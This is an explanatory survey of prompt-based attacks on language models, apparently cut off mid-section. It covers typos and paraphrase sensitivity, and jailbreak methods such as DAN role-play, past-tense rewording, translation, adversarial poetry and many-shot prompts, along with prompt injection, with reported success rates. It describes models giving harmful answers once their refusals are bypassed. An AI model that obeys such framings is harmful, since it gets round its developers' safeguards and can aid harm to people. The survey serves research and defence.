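# Prompt-based attacks on language and vision-language models

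## What is a prompt-based attack, and what kind of model does it act on?

A prompt-based attack is an input designed to make a language model produce an output its developer or user does not want. The target can also be a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. The attacker does not alter the model's program or training, only the prompt, which is everything the model receives before it answers, including instructions, the conversation so far, documents and, for some models, images. The unwanted output can range from a wrong answer in a reading test to advice on committing a crime. Some attackers write the prompt by hand, and others use a computer to search through hundreds of thousands of candidates.

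Why wording alone can do this is easier to see from what a language model computes.

### Tokens and probabilities

A language model reads and writes in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Many developers choose the pieces with byte-pair encoding. According to the slides for the University of Washington's *Tokenization* lecture, this algorithm starts from single characters, counts every adjacent pair in a collection of documents, joins the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Common words end up as single tokens and rare words as several. In the lecture notes for Columbia University's *COMS 4705*, a course on language processing, the stretched spelling "beeaaaach" becomes several tokens, while the long word "undoubtedly" stays as one. So a typo that a human reader barely notices can give the model a quite different sequence of tokens.

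Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and a neural network turns the sequence of vectors into a probability for every possible next token. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the example "So long and thanks for". Their illustrative model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program draws one of these at random according to its probability, adds it to the text and runs the network again. After "all", the word "the" has a probability of 0.77, so the continuation "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The same multiplication works for a whole answer $y$ of $n$ tokens after a prompt $x$:

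$$P(y \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x) \times P(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \dots \times P(y_n \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1})$$

The prompt $x$ appears in every factor, so any edit to it can change the probability of every possible answer, sometimes slightly and sometimes by a lot.

A model answers a question in the same way, by predicting the next token. After "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" the token "Charles" is likely because the training text contains many questions followed by their answers. Developers then strengthen this tendency with instruction tuning, which is further training on requests paired with suitable responses.

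A model's probabilities only partly resemble human expectations. In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) replaced words in natural sentences so that a chosen model rated the result at least as probable as the original. They then asked 100 native English speakers which version they would be more likely to encounter. The speakers systematically preferred the natural sentence, even where the strongest of the nine models did not. Those models are small and old, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current systems. The method is still relevant to what follows because it used a computer search to find sentences on which models and readers disagree.

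### Instructions, refusals and filters

A chatbot's user rarely sees the whole prompt. Developers usually begin it with a system prompt, a text that sets the model's task, role and tone. Jurafsky and Martin give a minimal example that tells the model to be a helpful assistant and answer concisely. When a user asks for the capital of France, the model receives the developer's instruction, a marker that opens the user's turn, and the user's question as one sequence. The developer's instruction has no separate channel, but training teaches the model to give it more weight.

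Developers also add safeguards, which *Jailbroken* (2023), a study of how safety training fails, divides into training that changes the model and filters that check its inputs and outputs. Refusal training teaches the model to decline requests its developer considers harmful. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and further training makes the preferred kind more probable. After enough of this training, a polite refusal is the most likely continuation of a harmful request, but its probability still depends on the prompt, as it does for any other continuation.

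The training does provide some protection. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had people attack models of three sizes, from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew, but plain models and models merely prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless did not.

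A safeguard classifier is a separate model that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. When a developer uses both a classifier and a main model that refuses dangerous requests, an attacker has to get past both, because the classifier can still block an answer that the main model gives.

### How an image enters the sequence

*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) describes a vision-language model as having three stages: an encoder that turns each kind of input into vectors, a fusion step that combines them, and a decoder that produces the output. In one common design, the encoder divides the picture into a grid of small squares and computes a vector for each. A 224 × 224 pixel picture divided into 14 × 14 pixel squares gives 16 × 16 = 256 vectors. Another layer converts these to the same length as the vectors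 for text tokens, and the program places them in the sequence next to the words. The network then applies the same operations at every position, and the picture changes the probability of the next token just as the words do.

Images suit attack methods that change an input in tiny steps, because a pixel can become very slightly brighter, while a token can only be replaced with another token. Developers often train image encoders first on large collections of images alone, and Jain and colleagues point out that noise built to fool ordinary image classifiers can then fool the encoder too. Researchers have concentrated on the visual side of the model, and 58 of the 65 works whose experiments the survey tabulates involve images or video.

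### A formal definition

Let $A$ be the set of prompts the attacker may use and $U$ the set of outputs that the developer or user does not want. The attacker looks for

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x \in A} P(y \in U \mid x),$$

the permitted prompt that makes an unwanted output most probable. In practice any prompt that makes it probable enough will do.

The familiar types of attack differ in their choice of $U$. If $U$ contains every incorrect answer to a question, the attack aims to cause a mistake. If it contains answers that the developer prohibits, the attack aims to bypass the safeguards. $U$ may also contain private data from the training text, or the hidden system prompt. Or it may consist of outputs that serve a task other than the one the user set, which Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) list as "goal hijacking" in *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*.

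The set $A$ gets less attention than $U$, but it separates the research traditions better. Work on images usually limits the change to each pixel to a small amount $\epsilon$, so that a person sees no difference. Work on text classifiers has used limits such as changing at most a tenth of the characters. Someone attacking a chatbot through its text box has no such limit and may surround a single request with three pages of fiction, provided the answer still gives them what they wanted.

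### One request in four versions

A cinema's chatbot might have a system prompt with instructions to discuss film reviews and never give away an ending. A user pastes in a review and asks whether the critic liked the film, and the chatbot correctly answers yes.

Now suppose the user asks whether the critic *enjoyed* the film, and the chatbot says no. This is an example of prompt sensitivity, not an attack. Prompt sensitivity is the degree to which a model's output changes when someone rewords a prompt without changing its meaning.

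Suppose instead that a rival studio wants the chatbot to give the wrong verdict, and computes which single letter of the review to change. The review still means the same thing to people, but the chatbot's answer flips. This is a classical adversarial example, a small change to the input (called a perturbation) that someone chose because it causes an error.

In the next version, the user also asks for the ending, and the chatbot declines. The user then rewrites the question as a scene between two invented characters, and the chatbot reveals the ending. This is a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. The word comes from phone owners, who used it for removing the manufacturer's restrictions.

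Finally, the user asks the original innocent question, but the review's author has inserted a sentence telling chatbots to report that the critic adored the film, and the chatbot does so. This is prompt injection, in which the model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction.

In a jailbreak, the user tries to break the developer's rules, whereas in a prompt injection the user is the victim and may never find out. Not everyone separates the terms this way. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), for instance, counts prompt injection as one of the techniques used in jailbreak prompts. The narrower sense of prompt injection is worth keeping, because protecting users from strangers' documents is a different job from restraining the users themselves.

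### Access, transfer and success

Attackers also differ in what they can see. An attacker with white-box access can see the model's internal parameters and calculate how each small change to the input would affect the output, while one with black-box access sees only the model's answers. Surveys add a gray-box category for partial knowledge. Black-box access also varies, since some services return only text and others also report the probabilities behind their answers, which gives the attacker more information. Of the 65 works that Jain and colleagues tabulate, 36 assume black-box access and 16 assume white-box access.

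The distinction matters less because attacks often transfer, which means they succeed on a model other than the one the attacker built them on. An attacker can therefore prepare an attack on a freely available model and use it on a closed one. An attack is universal if it works across many inputs, and a universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Once an expert has built a universal attack, anyone can copy it.

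Researchers usually measure an attack by its attack success rate, which is either the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful or the share of requests for which the judge counts a success within a stated number of attempts. The judge may be a person, a rule or another model, and the same set of answers can produce very different rates depending on how strict the judge is.

### From reading tests to role-play

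People were manipulating chatbots through conversation before most of these terms existed. In 2016, Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after users got it to post racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers. Systematic work on these attacks began with smaller systems and more mundane goals.

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) tested whether models that did well on a reading test understood what they read. Each test item was a Wikipedia paragraph and a question that the paragraph answered. Jia and Liang added a sentence to the end of the paragraph that resembled the question but did not answer it. To write it, their program replaced key words in the question with opposites or closely related words, invented a fake answer, and combined the altered question and fake answer into a statement. Paid workers then corrected the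 wording. For example, a question about which ABC division handles domestic television distribution led to a sentence about an NBC division and foreign distribution. The program chose from up to five such sentences, keeping the one that lowered the model's score the most.

Across sixteen published models, the average F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, fell from 75.4 to 36.4. When the program could add any string of words, grammatical or not, the average for four models fell to 6.7. Human readers fell from 92.6 to 79.5, but most of that drop comes from taking the worst of up to five tries. With one distracting sentence picked at random, people scored 89.2.

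Jia and Liang contrasted image attacks with their own attacks on reading models. An image classifier fails because it reacts to a change that doesn't affect what the image means, whereas the reading models missed a change in meaning and treated a sentence about NBC as though it were about ABC.

Later that year, *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) showed the oversensitive kind of failure in text too. Its method uses white-box access to estimate, from a single pass forward and back through the network, which character swap would raise the model's error most, whereas a black-box attacker would have to try the swaps one at a time. The gradient search behind later attack prompts grew out of this method. In one news item, changing the last letter of "mood" changed a classifier's label from "World", at 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", at 95%. On average, the method altered about 4% of the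 characters to fool the classifier, while the median accuracy of human readers dropped by less than two percentage points.

These attacks were made to measure, one per text. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, asked for a short string $t_{adv}$ that would work in front of any text $t$ from a dataset $\mathcal{T}$. They searched for the string with the lowest average loss,

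$$\arg\min_{t_{adv}} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}} \left[ \mathcal{L}(\tilde{y}, f(t_{adv}; t)) \right],$$

where $f$ is the model, $\tilde{y}$ the answer the attacker wants, and $\mathcal{L}$ a number that shrinks as the model's output gets closer to $\tilde{y}$. One task was to say whether a second sentence follows from a first. A single ordinary word in front of the second sentence cut accuracy, on pairs where it did follow, from about 89% to below 1%. A third model, which had played no part in the search, lost slightly more accuracy to the same word than the two models Wallace and colleagues had used to find it, falling from about 91% to 0.5%. Pairs that contradicted each other held up far better, and Wallace and colleagues linked the triggers to biases in the dataset, so part of what they had found was a fault in the training examples.

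They also attacked a text generator, OpenAI's GPT-2. Putting a nonsensical string in front of harmless input made it produce racist text, so the attack could cause harmful writing as well as wrong labels. A string they had found on a small version of GPT-2 also worked on a version three times the size.

Real users do not usually type nonsense, though, and developers wanted to find the failures that ordinary sentences would cause. Playing the enemy to find weaknesses is called red-teaming, a term that *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces to American military simulations of the 1960s. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) automated this work. One language model wrote questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered them, and a classifier flagged offensive answers. Half a million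 questions produced 18,444 offensive replies, or 3.7%. When the researchers trained the question-writer to provoke more of them, the rate passed 40%, but the questions became much less varied, and 78% of them contained the word "invisible". Other runs got the chatbot to repeat private training data and to give out real hospital phone numbers as its own.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and users found ways around its refusals the same day. The best-known early jailbreak came in December. According to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023), a 22-year-old student asked the chatbot to play DAN, a character free of its rules, and as DAN it answered questions it otherwise declined. Within days, some users found that the prompt had stopped working. Others reworded it until it worked again, and their numbered versions reached 5.0 by February. The computer scientist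 Luis Ceze told the newspaper that the model was only predicting the most probable next word, and a plausible reply to a threat is to act afraid and comply. Also in February, another young programmer got Microsoft's new Bing chatbot to reveal its confidential instructions.

By April 2023, the people writing jailbreak prompts included anonymous Reddit users, tech workers and university professors (Fortune, 2023). They needed only a text box, with no access to the model's gradients. Shen and colleagues later gathered 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023. These prompts averaged 555 tokens, 1.5 times as long as ordinary shared prompts. Of the 803 accounts that posted them, 632 did so only once, while 28 kept refining their prompts for more than 100 days.

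## How much can a small change of wording alter what a model does?

Researchers can measure prompt sensitivity most cleanly on questions that a model is allowed to answer and whose right answer is known. Refusal training doesn't affect these answers, so when a reworded question gets a worse answer, the wording is the likely cause. But it is hard to change the wording without changing the question. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) defines paraphrases as texts that have the same meaning but can use different words and structures, and gives examples of how much depends on context. "Financial institute" can replace "bank" in a sentence about depositing money, but not in one about tying up a boat. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) uses a more practical test, under which a change preserves meaning if the right answer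 stays the same and the question still contains the information needed to find it. Some of the larger effects below look smaller when judged by that test.

### Typos

Typos reduce the accuracy of nearly every model researchers have tested. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered one word in ten in questions from four benchmarks (standard test sets), either by replacing a letter with one from a neighbouring key or by swapping two adjacent letters. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the open model Qwen3.5-9B fell from 84.5% correct to 70.6% with wrong keys and to 56.9% with swapped letters. Adding filler words such as "um" had little effect, leaving it at 84.0%.

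GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from 2026, averaged 90.8% on the four benchmarks, but 81.5% with wrong keys. With step-by-step reasoning set to high effort, its average fell further, from 90.5% to 75.8%. Each figure is based on only 100 questions per benchmark, so the drop is more certain than the difference between the two modes.

The loss of accuracy probably starts when a typo splits a word into unfamiliar token fragments. Zhu and colleagues measured the model's attention, the weights that set how much each earlier token contributes to the next step of the computation, and found that these fragments often received a disproportionate amount. Copying the attention pattern from the clean question into the run on the misspelt one did not help, and it made accuracy significantly worse in three of four models, presumably because the attention went to the right position but the token there was still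 wrong. Restoring both the attention and the token vectors recovered 45% to 71% of the lost accuracy in three models.

Part of the loss in mathematics comes from changing the question, though. When a letter swap fell on a number, 77% of previously correct answers became wrong, compared with 33% when it fell elsewhere. Swapping the digits of 48 gives 84, for example, and a model that correctly solves the problem as typed is then marked wrong. Changed numbers don't explain the 33%, or the losses on benchmarks without arithmetic.

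Romanou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six open models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. They grouped their prompt changes by type and recorded the most harmful change in each group. The worst change to individual words, such as a typo, a split or merged word, or an extra space, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points, GPT-5's by 9.3 and the open models' by between 7.1 and 9.4. A typical typo does less harm. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, typos lowered Claude's score by about 2 points. Reasoning step by step made Claude more accurate overall but only reduced its average loss from word-level changes from 2.8 points to 2.4.

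### Synonyms and sentence structure

Rewording a whole question has a less consistent effect. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) used 599 questions from ARC, a multiple-choice school science test with an easier and a harder part. One small model reworded each question without changing the answer options, and another answered both versions. Accuracy fell by 0.06 to 0.10. Mistral-7B had the largest fall, from 0.84 to 0.74, on the easier part.

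Navarro Carranza suggests the models may have memorised some of the original questions, which rewording would disguise, but did not test this. A manual check also found that some rewrites had added or dropped information, and some errors seemed to come from forcing the model to answer with a single letter. The effect of wording alone is therefore probably smaller than the headline figure. For a minority of questions, the answer changed from wrong to right.

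In *Brittlebench*, even the most damaging kind of paraphrase lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 0.4 points and no open model's score by more than 1.2. GPT-5, running with minimal reasoning, lost 5.7 points. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues point out that machine rewriting may standardise the language and make a question easier. Rewording can also be used to improve performance. Wahle had models reformulate instructions and reports average gains of about 6% in writing titles, completing texts and summarising.

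### Layout

Changing a prompt's layout has little effect on the strongest models but can have a large effect on weaker ones. Romanou and colleagues put spaces, quotation marks or blank lines before and after the prompt. The worst of these changes lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B by 21.6 points, but that of Claude Opus 4.5 by only 1.9 and that of GPT-5 by only 0.8.

A change can also alter which model looks best, because it lowers some models' scores more than others'. A single change of any kind in the study reordered the six open models in 63% of cases. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier evaluation of 20 models on 39 tasks, with over 6.5 million test cases, in which paraphrasing the instructions also changed the rankings. A lead of two or three points on a leaderboard may therefore be due more to the prompt than to the models.

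### An irrelevant sentence

Jia and Liang's distracting sentences resembled the question, but added text can lower accuracy without resembling it. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) tested a model that answered questions by selecting operations such as "next" or "min". The researchers added content-free phrases to the questions, using words that the model associated with particular operations. Across four such phrases, accuracy fell from 33.5% to 3.3%. Content-free phrases without those words lowered it only to 27.1%.

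Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, looked for sentences that would mislead a modern reasoning model when added to any mathematics problem. Their method, CatAttack, runs for up to 20 rounds on each problem. In each round, one model proposes an addition, a cheaper model tries to solve the altered problem in place of the real target, and a judge model checks the answer. The cheaper model, DeepSeek V3, could solve 1,618 of the original problems, and the search found additions that misled it on 574 of them. Of those altered problems, 114 also appeared to mislead the stronger DeepSeek R1. When the researchers checked these by hand, only 60% had kept their original meaning, and R1 was really wrong on about 80% of that group, which leaves around 55 successful attacks.

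Rajeev and colleagues then kept three sentences that could follow any problem: some advice about saving money, a remark about how much cats sleep, and a question suggesting a wrong number. On 225 fresh problems, R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%. But they counted a problem as failed if *any* of the three sentences led to a wrong answer, which gives the attack three tries. If 1.5% is the chance of an error on one try, and tries are independent, then three tries at the unaltered problem would produce at least one error

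$$1 - 0.985^3 \approx 4.4\%$$

of the time, or nearly the whole effect. Real errors cluster on hard problems, so the true figure for three plain tries is probably lower. The results for single sentences are still the safer guide. The suggested number doubled R1's error rate, the savings advice multiplied it by 1.7, and the remark about cats left it unchanged, even though the abstract credits that remark with more than doubling the chance of an error. On 225 problems, doubling a rate of 1.5% means three or four extra mistakes.

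With the added sentences, 16% of R1's responses were also more than twice their original length, and whoever runs the model pays for the extra tokens.

*Lost in the Noise* (2026) offers some evidence about the mechanism. On simple arithmetic problems padded with irrelevant figures, a small reasoning model attended far more to the padding when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. This is only a correlation, and a model that has already gone wrong might also attend to the wrong words.

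### Rare tokens

A few tokens, called glitch tokens, can each make a model's output erratic on their own. According to *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026), these vocabulary entries occur too rarely in the training text for the model to learn a stable vector for them. When researchers asked text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, about "The Nitrome", it described the game studio Nitrome, but when they left out the space, it began describing curry.

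A glitch token is a single strange token that replaces several familiar ones, the reverse of a typo, which breaks a familiar token into strange pieces. *GlitchPatch* (2026) therefore proposes splitting glitch tokens up again, without changing the model's parameters. Most users will never type a glitch token by accident, but an attacker can search the vocabulary for them. Li and colleagues examined 182,517 tokens across seven models in this way in 2024.

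### Tone and gender in a patient's message

People ask chatbots whether to see a doctor, and a wrong answer could harm them. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 6,232 versions of clinical cases for *Sense and Sensitivity*. They filtered out cases where gender was medically relevant, then swapped or removed the patient's gender in some versions and made the message more colourful, or more anxious and hesitant, in others. Five models and ten physicians then decided whether the patient could stay at home, needed an appointment, or needed a test or referral. The answer key was the majority view of three physicians on the original message.

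GPT-4o scored 91.7% on the original messages, slightly above the physicians' 90.5%, but lost 10.1 points with a colourful tone. Changing the tone lowered scores more than changing the patient's gender for GPT-4o and two of the other models. DeepSeek-R1-32B, however, lost over 12 points under every kind of change, including a swap of the patient's gender. Most of the models also recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and rewriting the message often made this worse.

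A dramatic message might describe a more urgent case, so the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same after rewriting. Averaged over all four kinds of change, the models still lost between 1.3 and 14.2 points, with GPT-4o losing 3.6. The models therefore changed their advice where most doctors saw no reason to, a pattern that *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) had already reported. This is not a fair comparison of models with physicians, however, because the cases were chosen for the physicians' consistency.

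### How rigid scoring exaggerates the effect

Some of the sensitivity in the literature comes from the way researchers mark the answers. Suppose a test asks which gas plants take in to make sugar, and offers the options "carbon dioxide" and "oxygen". A common scoring program does not let the model write anything. It compares the probabilities that the model gives to the exact text of each option, and counts the higher one as the model's answer. Suppose two wordings of the question produce these probabilities:

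| Possible answer | Wording A | Wording B |
|---|---|---|
| carbon dioxide | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| CO2 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| oxygen | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The model gives the right gas a total probability of 0.80 under both wordings. But the program compares only "carbon dioxide" with "oxygen", so it marks the model right under A and wrong under B. A program that searches the model's free-form answer for the exact words "carbon dioxide" makes the same mistake.

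In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained one set of models on English documents and another on Spanish translations of them, so both sets saw the same facts. On the easier part of ARC, the smallest English model scored 71.6% and its Spanish counterpart 66.3% when a program compared probabilities. When the models wrote out their answers, they scored 33.1% and 33.2%.

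Their remedy, ParaEval, adds up to five paraphrases of every option and gives each option the score of its most probable version:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_i \; \max_j \; \log P\big(a_i^{(j)} \mid q\big),$$

where $q$ is the question and $a_i^{(j)}$ is the $j$-th phrasing of option $i$. In the example, "CO2" at 0.65 now beats "oxygen" at 0.20. This brought the gaps between the matched models below one point. Janeiro and colleagues also tried rewording the correct option alone, and accuracy on ARC rose by about 8% to 14%. That overstates how much knowledge the usual scoring misses, because the correct option gets several chances at a high score and each wrong option gets one. Rewording only the wrong options lowered accuracy by a similar amount.

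Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) make the broadest version of the objection in *Flaw or Artifact?*. They tested 7 models on 6 benchmarks, using 12 templates that phrased the instructions and laid out the options differently. On the harder part of ARC, Gemma-2's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.28 across templates when a program compared probabilities, but only 0.005 when another model read the answers and judged whether they were correct. The ranking of the four open models also became much more stable, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. The two methods gave similar results on a mathematics benchmark, where the scoring program could recognise equivalent expressions, so a program can score answers adequately if it accepts correct ones in different forms.

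However, using a model as the judge adds another prompt. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave five judge models the same material to grade under five wordings of each instruction, for a total of 825 experimental conditions. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Repeating an identical prompt gave 0.89. With reworded instructions, the models averaged 0.40, while human graders reached 0.80. The models' agreement was highest when they decided whether an answer followed from the evidence provided (0.69) and lowest when they gave a yes-or-no verdict on the overall quality of a reply in a conversation (0.26).

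Some of these rewordings may change the meaning. For example, asking whether a response is "clear and easy to comprehend" arguably sets a stricter standard than asking whether it is "understandable". But the human graders saw the same wordings and agreed much more.

Hua and colleagues' result still stands. Their judge was given the correct answer, a second judge model gave nearly identical scores on ARC, and human graders agreed with the verdicts. They showed that a model's *total* score changes little across reasonable templates, but individual answers are less stable. Human graders marked 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates, and only 73% of the questions got the same verdict every time. For Gemma-2 on the harder part of ARC, where the standard deviation was 0.005, the figure was 86%. The other seven questions changed verdict at least once, but the gains and losses nearly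 cancelled in the total.

The objection therefore invalidates much of the older evidence about templates and layout, and it fits the small paraphrase losses that Romanou and colleagues found in most models. It does not explain the effect of typos. Zhu and colleagues put letter swaps either in the relevant part of a problem or in an irrelevant sentence, and scored both versions in the same way. Accuracy fell by 21.0 points when the swaps were in the relevant part and by 2.5 points when they were in the irrelevant sentence. The objection also does not explain the medical results, where each decision was a plain yes or no.

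### The average and the worst case

Average accuracy describes the risk fairly well for an ordinary user, who types a question once in whatever words come to mind, but less well when an attacker chooses the wording to make the model fail.

Imagine a model that answers every question correctly under 99 wordings out of 100, with a different unlucky wording for each question. A researcher who tries 1,000 questions under 12 templates will measure an accuracy close to 99% each time, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 points, and will reasonably call the model stable. Yet someone who wants a wrong answer to one particular question can keep rewording it. After $k$ random wordings, the chance of at least one failure is

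$$1 - 0.99^k,$$

which is about 10% for 10 wordings, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300.

A second model might also score 99% because it always fails on ten of the 1,000 questions and never on the rest. Rewording the other 990 would then not help an attacker. Average accuracy cannot distinguish these two models.

Real models seem to fall in between. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small models to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but provoke errors. They tested these on factual questions that the target model had answered correctly in their original wording. A single paraphrase made GPT-5 answer 4.5% to 9.9% of these questions wrongly, depending on the dataset and the paraphrasing model. With five paraphrases, at least one succeeded on 11.9% to 26.0% of questions. If the errors were independent, that range would have been roughly 21% to 41%, so they do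 cluster on certain questions, but the extra tries still more than doubled the attacker's success rate in most settings. DeepSeek-R1 failed on between 33% and 65% of questions within five tries. A model judged whether each paraphrase kept the meaning, so some of these failures may again come from paraphrases that changed the question.

Older models could be much more sensitive to wording. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* cites a 2024 result in which Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.38% with its worst prompt and over 45 percentage points higher with its best. A user is unlikely to find the worst prompt by chance, but an attacker can search for it. Similarly, someone who keeps rewording a request that the model has refused has more chances to find a wording it accepts.

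## Which rephrasings get a model to answer what it would refuse?

People who write jailbreaks by hand usually change something specific, such as the speaker, the style, the language, the social pressure, or the preceding examples or conversation. Many of the best-known success rates date from 2024 or earlier. Developers have had time to respond, so an old figure is weak evidence about a current model unless someone has repeated the test on that model.

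### Role-play and other settings

Role-play gives the model a text in which a character other than the usual assistant is speaking. The request stays the same, but the most probable continuation is now what that character would say. The DAN prompts of 2022 and 2023 worked this way. Other jailbreaks replace the character with a type of document that normally contains a full explanation, such as an encyclopedia article.

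Famous templates of this kind now almost never work on the strongest models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) applied six fixed transformations to 7,826 harmful requests, for 46,956 attempts against each of two Anthropic models. The transformations included a DAN-style role, an encyclopedia framing, a cipher, and base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. An attempt counted as a success only if a first scorer flagged the answer as suspicious and at least four of five judge models then rated it harmful. Opus 4.8 gave 80 such answers (0.17%) and Fable 5 gave 17 (0.04%). The true rates may be slightly higher, since the judge models rated only the answers that the first scorer flagged.

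A less familiar framing can still work. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 50 harmful requests. Four comparison attacks scored 0%, in some cases because a filter blocked the prompt before it reached the model. An attack framed as jailbreaking research scored 38% with one judge model and 36% with another. A second version scored 8% with the first judge and 50% with the second, so only the first version's result is reasonably reliable.

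### Translation and encoding

An attacker can also translate a request into a language with little training text, or write it in code. This works only if the model can read the language or code but was trained on few refusals in it. In 2023, researchers got past GPT-4's refusals 79% of the time by translating requests. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, Said and Sani (2025) set out to check this result on later models.

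The study used 60 requests about problems such as local fraud, tampering with electricity meters and cheating in exams, and native speakers wrote versions in Hausa, a West African language. When the request was direct and in the present tense, GPT-5.1 gave unsafe answers to 38% of the English versions and 70% of the Hausa ones. Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 Pro gave unsafe answers more often in English than in Hausa, at 60% and 52% for Claude and 73% and 67% for Gemini. Those two differences are only four or five answers each and may be chance, but GPT-5.1's is too large to be chance. The high rates in English partly reflect how mild many of the requests were.

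### The past tense

One of the simplest rewordings turns a request for instructions into a question about how people did something in the past. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, used GPT-3.5 Turbo to reword 100 harmful requests this way, up to 20 times each, and counted a success if any attempt produced an unsafe answer. The success rate on GPT-4o rose from 1% for direct requests to 88%. Much of that increase comes from the repeated attempts. The first attempt alone reached 57%, which is the fairer comparison. The rates also depend on which model judges the answers. The 88% was measured with GPT-4 as the judge, and the same attack scored 65% with Llama-3 70B. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rates were 53% and 25%, respectively.

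Rephrasing a request in the past tense can also change its meaning. Suppose a chatbot must not reveal magicians' secrets, and a user asks how Victorian magicians sawed a person in half. The chatbot could reply with a history of the trick or with a working method, and only the working method breaks the rule. Andriushchenko and Flammarion noticed this with o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. Past-tense rephrasing had a 78% success rate against it, but many of the model's answers were too general to be of much use to an attacker.

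Putting a request in the past tense still drew more unsafe answers at the end of 2025. In Said and Sani's test, with one attempt per wording, the three models gave unsafe answers to 60.0% of requests in the present tense and 84.4% in the past tense. For English requests, GPT-5.1's rate rose from 38% to 83%. The requests were milder than those of 2024, so comparing the two sets of figures can't show whether models had improved.

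### Verse

In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) wrote 20 poems that approached a harmful subject through metaphor and ended with an explicit instruction. In a harmless example, they describe a baker's oven and then ask how to make a layered cake. Across 25 models, the poems got unsafe answers 62% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 20 and GPT-5 answered two.

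Twenty carefully written poems can't show how much the verse itself contributes, so Bisconti and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 turn 1,200 requests from a safety benchmark into verse and compared the results with the prose originals. On average, unsafe answers rose from 8.1% to 43.1%, but the effect varied too much between models to be called universal. The rate rose from 9.9% to 72.0% for DeepSeek's models and from 8.9% to 65.8% for Google's, but only from 1.8% to 8.7% for OpenAI's and from 2.1% to 5.2% for Anthropic's. Claude Haiku 4.5 became slightly safer, with its rate falling from 2.3% to 0.6%.

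Some of the smallest models resisted best, and GPT-5 Nano answered none of the 20 poems. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that a small model may fail to work out the request behind the metaphor. They did not test which part of a poem (the metaphors, the metre or the story) gets models to answer.

The exact figures also call for caution. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the verse versions and was both one of the three judges and one of the 25 targets. The judges could also count an answer as unsafe if it willingly engaged with a harmful request but contained no instructions, although human reviewers largely agreed with their verdicts on a sample of 600 answers. Bisconti and colleagues withheld the poems for safety reasons, which the security expert Bruce Schneier criticised in *Prompt Injection Through Poetry* (2025). Without the poems, outsiders can't check the 62% figure. The comparison on the 1,200 requests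 is better evidence, and outsiders could more easily repeat it using their own verses.

### Many examples in one prompt

Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. In many-shot jailbreaking, an attacker exploits this by inventing a long dialogue in which an assistant answers one forbidden question after another, then adding the real request. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) found in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* that five of these exchanges had no effect on Claude 2.0, while 256 worked consistently on tasks ranging from insults to violent and deceitful content.

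Success grows with the number of examples $n$ according to a power law:

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(\text{harmful answer} \mid n \text{ examples})\big] = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$$

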